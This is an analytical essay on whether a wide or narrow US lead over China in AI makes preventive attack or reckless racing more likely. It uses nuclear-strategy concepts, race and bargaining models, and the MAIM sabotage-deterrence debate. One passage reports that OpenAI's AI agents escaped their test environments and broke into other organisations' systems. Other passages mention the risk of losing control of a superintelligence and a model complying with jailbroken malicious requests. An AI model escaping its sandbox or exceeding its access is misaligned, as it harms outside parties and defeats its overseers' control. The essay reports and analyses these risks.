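# How the size of a perceived AI lead affects crisis stability and arms-race stability

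## What a lead in AI is, and what the two kinds of stability mean

The United States and China are the two strongest competitors in artificial intelligence, and both governments expect AI to affect the military balance between them. Most estimates put the United States ahead. That lead may make the world more or less safe depending on whether it is one month, nine months or three years long.

If an American developer leads by one month, it may lose first place by stopping to check a dangerous system, and a Chinese developer can hope to overtake it by skipping the same checks. If the lead is three years, the American developer has time to be careful. But the Chinese government may then expect the United States to become able to dictate terms to it, and may consider using force while force would still work. A lead of nine months might avoid the worst of both problems, or it might produce both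 at once.

Nuclear strategists faced a similar pair of dangers during the Cold War, and much of the vocabulary for discussing AI comes from them. They asked whether a given weapon would make either side more likely to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) and whether it would start a competition to build weapons (arms-race stability).

### Crisis stability

Two states have crisis stability when neither gains by striking first when tensions are high. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) traces the first long account of the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. Schelling noticed that a state may attack because it fears being attacked.

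If each side can destroy the other's bombers and missiles, whoever fires first will face much weaker retaliation. Each government knows this, and knows that the other knows it, so each has reason to fear an attack even from an opponent that would prefer peace. That fear makes each side more willing to strike, which in turn increases the other's fear.

Suppose a government expects to lose ten cities if it strikes first, fifty if the enemy does, and none if both hold back. Waiting gives it lower expected losses only if it puts the chance of an enemy strike below one in five. If both sides moved their missiles onto submarines that nobody could find, the government might still lose forty-five cities after striking first. It would then have to be more than 90 percent sure of an attack before striking first made sense. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Crisis Stability, Arms Race Stability,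 and Arms Control Issues*, part of a 1985 study for the US Congress, made the general point that forces add to crisis stability when they shrink the difference between striking first and striking second.

Schelling did not think the fear of surprise attack was the main cause of wars. He thought it worsened a serious quarrel that already existed. Acton adds that the outcome depends on panic, bad advice and misreading as well as on the hardness of silos and the accuracy of missiles, and that these human factors are harder to model. No state has yet used a nuclear weapon because of this fear, so the historical evidence consists of plans and alerts rather than wars. Soviet war planning in the 1960s rested entirely on pre-empting an American attack, and in October 1969 China's defence minister put its nuclear forces on alert because he feared an imminent Soviet strike.

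### Arms-race stability and the security dilemma

Arms-race stability concerns what states build over years. Two states have it when neither feels pressure to build faster, or less carefully, because of what the other builds. The nuclear definitions leave out carelessness. The Office of Technology Assessment's chapter covered the scope and pace of the competition, and Acton considers only build-ups driven by fear of a first strike. A definition for AI should include carelessness because a rushed system may endanger its makers as well as their rival.

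The security dilemma underlies both kinds of instability. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, defined it as a situation where many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. A navy of that size could also raid Germany's trade and cut off its colonies, whether or not Britain wanted to.

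According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, which can mean two things. The first, which matters mostly for arms races, is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of attacking forces. If it takes less, each side can answer the other's build-up with a smaller one of its own, and the race dies down. The second, which matters mostly for crises, is whether a state does better to use its existing forces first or to absorb the enemy's attack.

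Jervis also wrote that a state that is hard to hurt can relax, and so can its neighbours, unless it is hard to hurt because it is much more powerful than they are. In that case they will worry that it can exploit them while staying safe itself, and they will arm. By this reasoning, an AI lead that protects its holder does not necessarily reassure other states.

### How one measure can help and harm

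A measure can improve one kind of stability and damage the other. In March 1969 President Nixon announced Safeguard, a system of interceptor missiles meant mainly to protect some of America's land-based nuclear missiles, some bomber bases and the command centre in Washington. In theory this improved crisis stability, because the Soviet Union had less to gain from attacking if more American missiles would survive.

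The National Academies' *Strategic Defensive Arms Control* recounts that the scientists who opposed Safeguard worried about the arms race. They argued that adding warheads would cost the Soviet Union much less than adding interceptors would cost the United States, and that each side would build more if it doubted its missiles could still get through. The administration replied that a limited defence of missile sites would not provoke a large response because it left cities open to retaliation. The Senate approved the first phase by 51 votes to 50.

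The opponents had some evidence in America's own behaviour. The United States had decided to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile in large part because the Soviet Union was building defences around Moscow. The parallel is imperfect, since the Moscow system protected a city and Safeguard mostly protected weapons. This step in the arms race also weakened crisis stability, because a large force of accurate missiles with several warheads each is well suited to destroying the other side's missiles on the ground. Nobody knows how the Soviet Union would have responded to a finished Safeguard. A 1972 treaty limited each side to two missile defence sites, and by 1975 the United States had shut down the only one it built.

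Having fewer weapons does not always make the balance more stable. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, argued that a measure's effect on stability depends on whether the weapons are suited to retaliating or to striking first, and has little to do with whether it means more arms or fewer.

The closest nuclear counterpart to a wide AI lead is a case where only one side has good defences. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that a large American advantage in missile defence might lead Soviet decision-makers to expect an American first strike and try to strike first themselves. But if they were confident that American policy ruled out a first strike, the same advantage should make the balance more stable. The effect of the lead therefore depended on what the trailing side believed about the leader's intentions.

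Governments also want things other than stability. According to the 1985 chapter, the United States might welcome an arms race if it was sure of winning at an acceptable cost, but such a race could just as well be expensive and settle nothing. Schelling himself had mixed views. *Strategy and Arms Control*, which he wrote with Morton Halperin, looked for ways two enemies could avoid a war neither wanted. Yet *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on his legacy, describes a memo that reached President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961, in which Schelling recommended planning for limited nuclear strikes as a way of bargaining. A government may likewise want an AI lead for the leverage it brings, and accept some instability to get it.

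### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A state makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes the other side is about to strike. It makes a preventive attack because it expects to be weaker later. A pre-emptive attacker is thinking about the next hours or days, while a preventive attacker is thinking about the next months or years and may attack when there is no crisis.

Pre-emptive and preventive motives can occur together. Jervis points out that in 1914 both sides thought whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation, which gave them a reason to pre-empt. Germany also had a preventive motive, because it saw war as the way to avoid a drastic loss of influence. A generation earlier, Bismarck had called preventive war "committing suicide from fear of death", but he also thought a government that regarded war as inevitable would be foolish to let the enemy choose the moment.

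The main reason to distinguish the two is that they have different remedies. Missiles on hidden submarines remove most of the reason for pre-emption, but they reassure a government much less if it expects its rival's AI to be able to find those submarines in three years. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* takes seriously the possibility that sensor networks and pattern-recognition software could one day track submarines and mobile missile launchers well enough to put a state's power to retaliate in doubt. Promises from the leader may not help much either, because a rising power cannot easily bind itself not to use its future strength (the commitment problem).

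The literature uses the term "crisis stability" loosely. Acton's definition covers only the fear that the other side is about to use nuclear weapons, so it would exclude a preventive attack on a rival's AI programme. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* uses both "preventive" and "preemptive" within a few sentences to explain the concept. The broader sense, which includes preventive attacks, is more useful for AI because people worry most about a preventive attack by the trailing side.

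### What a lead is measured in

When people say that the United States is nine months ahead, they usually mean that the best Chinese model today can do about what the best American model could do nine months ago. This measures the lead in time, so the gap in ability it represents depends on how fast the field is moving. If progress doubles in speed, a nine-month lead represents twice as large a gap.

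A lead can also be in computing power, meaning the number and quality of the chips a side has for training and running its models. If two countries have equally good models but one can run five times as many copies, that country is ahead. Computing power also gives some idea of how the gap may change, since the side with more of it can attempt larger training runs next year.

The third meaning of a lead is an advantage in what a side can do with its AI, in war or in the economy. This can differ greatly from the gap between models. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), a study by a Washington think tank, described a Chinese programme of "intelligentization" that depends on building AI into the armed forces as a whole, and judged its success uncertain. It also noted that the major advances in AI up to then had been largely civilian. A country with the best models can get little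 military benefit from them, and a country some months behind can get more by adopting its own models faster.

The best measure of a lead depends on the danger in question. Measuring it in months shows how long a developer could pause for safety work and still be ahead. A government deciding whether to attack should care more about military and economic effect, and about computing power as a sign of future capability. So the same lead can be narrow for one purpose and wide for another, and estimates of its present size vary with what they measure.

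These quantities affect decisions only through what people believe about them. Jervis argued that decision-makers act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are. When American officials debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country's margin of safety was large enough to survive the Soviet Union getting ahead, while supporters thought that a Soviet bomb first would mean near-certain catastrophe. In 1914 the belief that attack had the advantage was wrong, as the trenches showed, but it still added to the pressure to strike first. Mistaken beliefs can also reduce danger. Jervis thought the 1950s would have been more dangerous if decision-makers had understood how exposed their own forces were.

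Such mistakes are easy to make with AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes early periods of hype, when people think a technology works better than it does, and later "trust gaps", when it works better than they think. The perceived lead can therefore be too large or too small, and the two sides may misjudge it differently, so both might believe they are behind.

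### The terms of race models

The other main source of vocabulary is a small group of formal models of technology races. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, each tempted to skimp on precautions to win. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) applies a related idea to two states developing a technology that could harm them both, and examines how factors such as their relative technical knowledge change the risks they take.

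The **safety-performance trade-off** is the choice between making an AI system safer and making it more capable or finishing it sooner. A developer can make a system much safer with little loss of speed or capability if the trade-off is mild, but each month of testing sets it back a month relative to its rival if the trade-off is severe.

**Enmity** is how bad a competitor thinks it would be for its rival to win. A company that would be almost as happy for its rival to succeed has little reason to cut corners, but a government that thinks a rival's victory would come close to ending its independence may accept a considerable chance of disaster to prevent it. Armstrong and colleagues found that more enmity and more teams can both raise the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill in deciding who finishes first.

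**Decisiveness** is how likely a small performance advantage is to win the race. In a highly decisive race, the slightly better system nearly always wins, so a little corner-cutting can change the result. Luck and other factors give the weaker competitor a fair chance of winning when the race is less decisive.

A **decisive advantage** is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will even on a nuclear-armed rival. This is different from a decisive race, because even a very decisive race can have a modest prize, such as a few profitable years in the software market. Much of the alarm about wide leads depends on the prize being a decisive advantage, or on the trailing side believing that it is.

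People hold four main views on how the size of a lead affects stability. The first is that a wide lead is safest because it gives the leader time to be careful. The second is that a wide lead is dangerous because the trailing side may attack before the gap becomes permanent. The third is that the risk changes direction at a moderate lead, though people who hold this view disagree on whether that is the best position or the worst. The fourth is that the size of the lead matters less than the race itself.

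## The view that a wide lead is safest because the leader can afford care

Making an AI system safe can be slow, because engineers have to test it, find out why it misbehaved, change it and test it again. People who think a wide lead is safest want the United States to get well ahead of China and use some of that lead time for this work.

### The argument for a healthy lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of the argument in "The Free World Must Prevail", part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems would take over AI research and go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months. He thought that controlling such systems would raise new technical problems, and that the leader might have to pause for perhaps six months at a critical moment or move much of its computing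 power from capability research to alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

A leader could take this care only by "cashing in" part of its lead. With a two-month lead, Aschenbrenner wrote, the United States would have "no margin at all for safety" and would almost certainly keep racing for fear that China would get there first. He thought a lead of about two years would give the United States enough time.

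He considered a treaty but thought it fanciful. Two governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand that falling a few months behind might mean falling behind for good, so each would be tempted to cheat. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could cut their nuclear arsenals safely because each kept thousands of weapons, and a side that cheated by building more would have gained little. But when a technology is changing fast, a secret crash programme can give the side that cheats an overwhelming advantage.

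Aschenbrenner therefore wanted the deal to come once it was clear that the United States would win the race. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems. He expected China to agree because it would have no better option.

In this argument, the lead first gives the leader time to be careful, and later gives it enough power to make others careful too. Making others careful probably requires a much larger lead. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the technology that let the American-led coalition destroy Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war in 1991, and could overcome even a nuclear deterrent. So the lead he recommended for safety would also be a decisive advantage.

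The Trump administration also wants a wide lead, but its officials argue for it differently. Trump's preamble to the July 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted in Computer Weekly, calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a matter of national security. Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ranked China overtaking the United States as a bigger AI risk than safety or job losses. When the heads of several AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, Trump replied that he wanted to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins". According to Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, he also said that winning would help address the risks, but did not specify what rules he would support.

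Aschenbrenner valued the lead partly because the United States could lose some of it without falling behind. Trump treats it as a reason not to slow down, and his administration "flatly rejected" the companies' calls for a slower pace, in the words of Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. Trump's position makes sense if the main danger is what China would do with better AI, because the lead then protects Americans even if they never give any of it up. But the leader has to give up some of its lead to reduce the danger of an American system that its own developers cannot control.

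Some AI developers make an argument closer to Aschenbrenner's. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chip exports, which it thought could help secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The company has a commercial interest in these controls because they would hold back its Chinese competitors.

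In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that developers could greatly reduce the risk by spending an extra year or two on alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability. He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, but that this had changed. He proposed that companies in democratic countries slow down together and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He believed the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing. But if democratic countries delayed by a year or two while China kept going, the delay would use up the entire lead of 12 to 24 months that his company hopes to secure.

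### A model of the race

Armstrong and colleagues expressed the argument as a mathematical model of a race. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins.

The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

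Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the trailing team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. It would then win, and its AI would work with a probability of about *s* − *D*, so that is also the expected value of overtaking. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability *s* and the trailing team values that success at 1 − *e*. It is indifferent between the two when

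*s* − *D* = *s*(1 − *e*)

which simplifies to

*s* = *D*/*e*

If the leader takes more precautions than this, the trailing team does better by overtaking. The leader must then cut its precautions to get back in front, the trailing team cuts again, and so on until the leader's safety falls to *D*/*e*. The leader has no reason to go lower, because it already wins and would only make its AI more dangerous. Safety cannot exceed 1, so a lead of *e* or more allows complete safety.

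For example, suppose enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the trailing team's expected payoff is 0.4 from overtaking and only 0.3 from staying behind, so it overtakes. If the leader chooses 0.4, both options have an expected payoff of 0.2, so the trailing team gains nothing by overtaking. The leader's AI then has a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster. The table gives the disaster risk for other leads and levels of enmity.

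| Lead (*D*) | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

At maximum enmity, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.8 reduces the risk from 80 percent to 20 percent. This is the simplest form of the view that a wide lead is safest. But only the ratio of lead to enmity matters, so cutting enmity to a quarter has the same effect as quadrupling the lead. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that rivals could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging into joint projects.

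The model measures the lead in units of safety. A lead of 0.2 is just enough to offset what a rival gains by giving up a fifth of full precautions. Converting this into months requires knowing how long full precautions take. If they take only Aschenbrenner's six-month stop, and each month contributes equally, a two-month lead equals 0.33 and leaves a 67 percent risk at maximum enmity. A six-month lead removes the risk, so extending it to two years adds no safety. If full precautions take five years, a two-year lead still leaves a 60 percent risk at maximum enmity. The case for a very wide lead is therefore strongest if making AI safe takes a long time, but nobody knows how long it will take.

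The safety of a lead also depends on who is in second place. The formula uses the gap between the top two teams, which tends to shrink as more teams join. With maximum enmity, and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average risk is 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. The closest rival of a leading American company may be another American company, and then a national lead over China does not give it much room to be careful. Amodei's proposal that companies in democratic countries slow down together would help, because they would act more like a single team.

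### Which assumptions the result depends on

The leader in the model cares about winning and about whether its AI works, but gains nothing from winning by a wide margin. It therefore gives up as much of its lead as it can usefully trade for safety. A government that wants a wide margin for its own sake, as Trump appears to, would give up less. Whether real leaders slow down has to be settled by evidence.

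Armstrong and colleagues also treated the race as a single event, in which each team chooses its level of safety once and the leader can use up its lead without needing it again. Anthropic expects a continuing contest with no finish line. A lead can run out in such a contest. If a developer starts ten months ahead and spends six extra months on safety with each new generation of models, while its rival spends none, the developer will be four months ahead after the first generation and two months behind after the second.

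A leader can take time for safety without losing its lead if it regains that time as fast as it uses it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argued that the United States can do so because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. Parrack estimated that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research about 1.9 times as fast. The gain in speed is smaller because researchers cannot run all their experiments at once. On these estimates, an American lab could match its rival's pace with less than a third of its computing power and use the rest for safety and security.

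This would make the one-shot assumption much less important, since the leader could keep devoting resources to safety year after year. The argument depends on export controls continuing to work and on American labs keeping their secrets. Parrack called the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can copy or steal the models.

The model assumes that safety always reduces performance. Parrack gave reasons to doubt this too. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, after its AI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. If carelessness wastes more time than it saves, a trailing team cannot catch up by being careless, and even a narrow lead may be fairly safe. It seems plausible that skipping basic precautions, such as secure test environments, wastes more time than it saves, but less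 plausible that skipping a six-month halt does.

In the model, the team with the higher score always wins, but in a real race luck would play some part. Suppose luck adds a random amount to the difference in scores, with every value between −0.5 and 0.5 equally likely. If enmity is 1 and each team chooses its best level of safety given the other's choice, the disaster risk is about 49 percent at a lead of 0.2 and 36 percent at a lead of 0.8. The wider lead is still safer, but it reduces the risk by 13 percentage points instead of 60, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on how reliably the higher score wins. Part of the reason for the smaller benefit is that the trailing team can now win, and its safety level falls from 0.43 to 0.23 as the lead grows.

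The conclusion depends much more on the assumption that only the winner's AI is dangerous. When the leader settles at a safety level of *D*/*e*, the trailing team is just behind it with a safety level of *D*/*e* − *D*. At maximum enmity this is zero for any lead below 1, so the losing team takes no precautions, and its AI would be certain to cause a disaster if it ran anyway. A team that expected to run its AI after losing would presumably take more care, but the model does not cover that case.

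In practice, labs that are behind in the race still run their systems. Anthropic reported that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cited a finding by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Chinese labs often publish their models for anyone to download, and users can then remove any safeguards. These figures suggest that an American lead would leave some badly protected systems in use, though they do not show that the race made the labs careless.

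The leader would therefore have to get other countries to take precautions too. Anthropic thinks that safety talks with China go best when the United States is far ahead, and Seth quoted Bessent as saying that China was willing to discuss AI only because America led. The evidence for this is thin, since China may have had other reasons to talk. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a system to alert each other to serious AI incidents. But Curi and Caputo reported that in the same month China's foreign ministry pushed back on American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering". So far, the American lead has coincided with talks and an agreement on a warning system, but not with an agreement to slow down.

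Finally, nobody in the model can attack. The trailing team can only take more risks or accept defeat, and the conclusion that a wide lead is safest depends on this restriction. At an enmity of 0.5, the trailing team benefits from being far behind. Its expected value rises from 0.2 when the lead is 0.2 to 0.5 when the lead is 0.5 or more, because the leader's AI is then completely safe. But at an enmity of 1, its expected value is zero however careful the leader is. If it could attack, even an attack that would probably fail might seem worthwhile, since no outcome in the model is worse for it than the leader's success.

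The model also holds enmity fixed, but in practice it may grow with the lead. The Chinese government might mind far more if the United States could dictate terms to it than if the United States had only slightly better AI. If enmity rose from 0.5 to 1 while the lead grew from 0.2 to 0.4, the leader's safety would stay at 0.4, so the leader would be no more careful despite its wider lead.

Aschenbrenner wrote that the incentives for first strikes would be "tremendous", at least initially, and that states would want to disable an enemy's superintelligence computers before the enemy gained a permanent lead. He hoped his proposed deal would prevent a last attempt at sabotage. But he would offer it only once the United States was clearly going to win, when China might have little time left for an attack to work.

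## The view that a wide lead is dangerous because the trailing side may attack

Aschenbrenner's deal depends on China believing an American promise not to interfere in its affairs. But China could not enforce that promise once the United States had superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks). A government that foresees this may attack first, even if neither side wants conquest and both know exactly how strong the other is.

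### Why a state might refuse every offer

Because war is destructive, two states should be able to find a division of what they are disputing that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995) asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why they sometimes fail to do so. One reason he gave is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger will be able to demand more next year than it can today, and no court or police force can hold it to this year's bargain.

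Fearon argued that a weakening state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. A lead in AI, for example, might let the United States dictate the future of Taiwan or the terms of trade without ever attacking China.

In Fearon's model, two states divide something worth 1 in every period, and the winner of a war gets all of it from then on. The trailing side's average payoff from war is its chance of winning minus the cost of fighting. This payoff is *F0* if it fights now and *F1* if it fights one period later, when the leader is stronger. When payoffs are averaged over time, the present period has a weight of 1 − *d* and all later periods together have a weight of *d*, where *d* is between 0 and 1.

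Once the leader is stronger, it will leave the trailing side just enough to make war not worth fighting, which is *F1*. A promise of anything more would be empty, because the leader would gain by breaking it. Today, though, the leader can offer as much as everything, which is worth 1. Peace is therefore worth at most (1 − *d*) + *d* × *F1* to the trailing side, and it attacks if

*F0* > (1 − *d*) + *d* × *F1*

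Suppose the trailing side has an even chance of winning now, war costs it 0.1, and *d* is 0.9. *F0* is then 0.4. The best available peace is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × *F1*, which is less than 0.4 if *F1* is below one third. *F1* already subtracts the cost of war, so the trailing side attacks if it expects its chance of winning to fall from 50 percent to below about 43 percent.

If war costs 0.45 instead, *F0* is only 0.05. Having everything for one period is worth more, at 0.1, and *F1* cannot be negative, because the trailing side could always give in and get nothing. So attacking is never better than waiting, however far the trailing side's power is going to fall. The table shows how low the later chance of winning must be before attacking is worthwhile for a trailing side that has an even chance today.

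| Cost of war | *d* = 0.8 | *d* = 0.9 | *d* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35% | 43% | 49% |
| 0.3 | never pays | 41% | 49% |
| 0.45 | never pays | never pays | 49% |
| 0.5 | never pays | never pays | never pays |

Raising the cost of war hardly changes the threshold for attack until the cost is high enough to rule out attack altogether. This is because a later war would be costly too, and the stronger leader would exploit that by demanding more. War between nuclear powers might well cost more than either could hope to win, in which case the trailing side would not attack. But the model measures cost against the value of what is in dispute, so a government that thinks its survival is at stake will accept a costlier war than it would over trade.

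The inequality also assumes that the leader makes the most generous offer possible. If the leader would give up only half of what is in dispute today, the 43 percent threshold rises to 49 percent. Real states may therefore fight over smaller shifts than the inequality suggests.

### Sudden shifts and gradual ones

In this model, the expected change in power matters more than the current gap. With the cost of war still at 0.1 and *d* at 0.9, a trailing side with a constant 30 percent chance of winning stays at peace, because fighting is worth 0.2 to it and peace can be worth up to 0.28. A state that has a 60 percent chance today but expects only 40 percent in the next period attacks, even though it is currently stronger, because fighting is worth 0.5 to it and peace at most 0.37.

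A state whose chance of winning has already fallen to 20 percent does not attack, whatever it expects, because its expected payoff from fighting is only 0.1. So a wide lead is most dangerous while it is forming and the trailing side is still strong enough to gain from attacking.

The speed of the change also matters. If the trailing side's chance of winning falls from 50 to 10 percent in eight steps of five points, one per period, the leader can concede enough at each step to prevent an attack. In the first period, it would have to hand over 85 percent of what is in dispute. If the whole fall comes at once, even handing over everything would not prevent an attack.

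Powell (2006) generalized this in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Fighting follows if power shifts within one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting. Powell used this condition to explain preventive and pre-emptive wars, and wars over territory that would make its new owner stronger.

In Powell's version of the preventive-war model, the weakening state makes the offers, so it keeps whatever both sides save by avoiding war. It therefore takes a larger shift in power to make attacking worthwhile. If war would destroy a tenth of what is in dispute, and the future counts almost as much as the present, the trailing side's chance of winning has to drop suddenly by more than 11 percentage points. In Fearon's version, with the same patience and similar losses from war, almost any drop is enough. The danger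 therefore depends partly on which side would have more power in later bargaining, and that would probably be the state with far better AI.

Powell also described a cause of war that requires no shift in power. A state may attack because deterring its rival indefinitely would cost more than one attempt to remove the threat. An endless AI race could put the trailing side in this position, since it would have to keep buying chips and power stations to avoid falling further behind.

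Fearon noted that a rising state can gain by limiting its new strength, or by passing some of it to its rival, if that prevents an attack. For this reason, European powers that gained territory were sometimes willing to let their rivals make compensating gains. An AI leader could in principle cap its own data centres or share its models, but the limit would have to be one it could not quickly lift.

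### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage might impose such a limit. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. They predicted that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for sole dominance through AI. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

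A rival's superintelligence could threaten the trailing side in two ways. If the leader kept control of it, the leader might be able to dominate everyone else. If the leader lost control, the system might harm everyone, which gives the trailing side a reason to intervene even against a leader it trusts. A careful leader would weaken this second reason to intervene, as people who favour a wide lead hope. But the leader's care would not weaken the first reason, and might strengthen it, because a carefully built superintelligence would be more likely to obey its owner.

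The trailing side has options short of war. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that begins with espionage and moves up to covert operations that degrade the training of a new model, then to open cyberattacks and, near the top, physical strikes on data centres. A state can start low and climb if its rival carries on. It loses much less by taking the lower steps than by going to war, so by Fearon's reasoning those steps should become attractive at smaller shifts in power.

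The argument applies whichever country is ahead. In the TIME article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and colleagues asked American readers to imagine that Beijing had overtaken American labs and was close to AI that could improve itself. They thought the United States might then reasonably turn to sabotage. But the argument depends on the size of the gap. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically give the United States supremacy. If Chinese systems always remained nearly as good as American ones, China would be unlikely to lose its place as a great power.

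Mutual vulnerability is supposed to stabilise the race because neither side can expect a bid for dominance to succeed, so each has a reason to hold back from developments that alarm the other. The threat of sabotage might also ease the commitment problem, since the trailing side would not have to trust the leader's promise to limit itself. If the leader broke the promise, the trailing side could sabotage the leader's project.

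But this works only while the trailing side can still carry out the threat. If the leader came close to having AI that could protect its data centres from any attack, the trailing side would again have a reason to attack while it still could.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, therefore described MAIM as something states would have to maintain. They recommended talks about which projects would provoke sabotage, an agreed ladder of escalation, and checks on where advanced chips are and what data centres are doing. They also wanted states not to harden their data centres in ways rivals might see as a drastic escalation. They hoped the arrangement would hold for some years, until states could move to one that was easier to verify.

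MAIM is both a prediction that states will threaten each other's AI projects and a recommendation that they keep those projects open to attack. The prediction could be right even if the recommendation is unwise.

### Red lines and gradual progress

Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compared MAIM with nuclear deterrence and found it weaker on almost every point. One of their main objections was that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch, which is an unmistakable sign of attack. Because AI systems improve gradually, a leader could reach superintelligence through steps that each seem too small to justify an attack.

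Hendrycks and Khoja replied that one activity does stand out, an "intelligence recursion" in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without human researchers. They also argued that a threat doesn't need an exact trigger. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has seemed eager to test that threshold.

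The cyberattack example shows that a vague threat can work when the forbidden act is a distinct event. A state knows when it is shutting down another country's power grid. It is harder to tell when AI research has been handed over to machines, because a company can automate one task at a time. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages may already have begun, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents. States could easily disagree about whether a threat against "fully autonomous" research covered a project that still had a few human researchers.

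Gradual progress also reduces the motive for attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the think tank RAND, Mazarr expects superintelligence to come from "a thousand incremental steps" and to reach some fields long before others. People would still have to test new discoveries and build factories for new products. On this view, neither state would gain the power to impose its will in a single moment, and neither government would face the sudden loss of power that makes preventive war attractive.

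This fits Powell's condition well. If progress is too gradual to provide a red line, it may also be too gradual to make the trailing side attack. MAIM is meant for a case where progress speeds up after a gradual start. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could quickly put one country far ahead, even if it started with a lead of only a few months.

The two camps therefore disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve once it does most of its own research, and how quickly that would change the balance of power. Faster research by one side need not quickly weaken the other militarily. Rendall and colleagues note that Fearon has since argued that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If so, *F1* would not fall far, and the trailing side would have less reason to attack.

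### Progress that is hard to see

A state can act on a red line only if it can tell that its rival has crossed it. Wildeford and Delaney doubted that states could always tell. Developers might hide data centres underground or spread the training of a model over many sites. Even if they worked in the open, a rival might not be able to judge how dangerous their systems were. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argued that reliable observation is harder than the proponents of MAIM acknowledge.

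Hendrycks and Khoja pointed out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to bury. They also described security at most labs as "remarkably lax", so foreign intelligence services should be able to learn a good deal. They added that a state that could not see what its rival was doing might strike early out of fear, whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM.

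The proposal's claim that large data centres are hard to hide is well supported, but satellite pictures don't show what the chips inside are doing. The same machines could be answering customers' questions or running thousands of automated researchers. A rival would need spies, intercepted data or inspectors to find out which. The proposal therefore depends on labs remaining easy to spy on or on governments agreeing to inspections.

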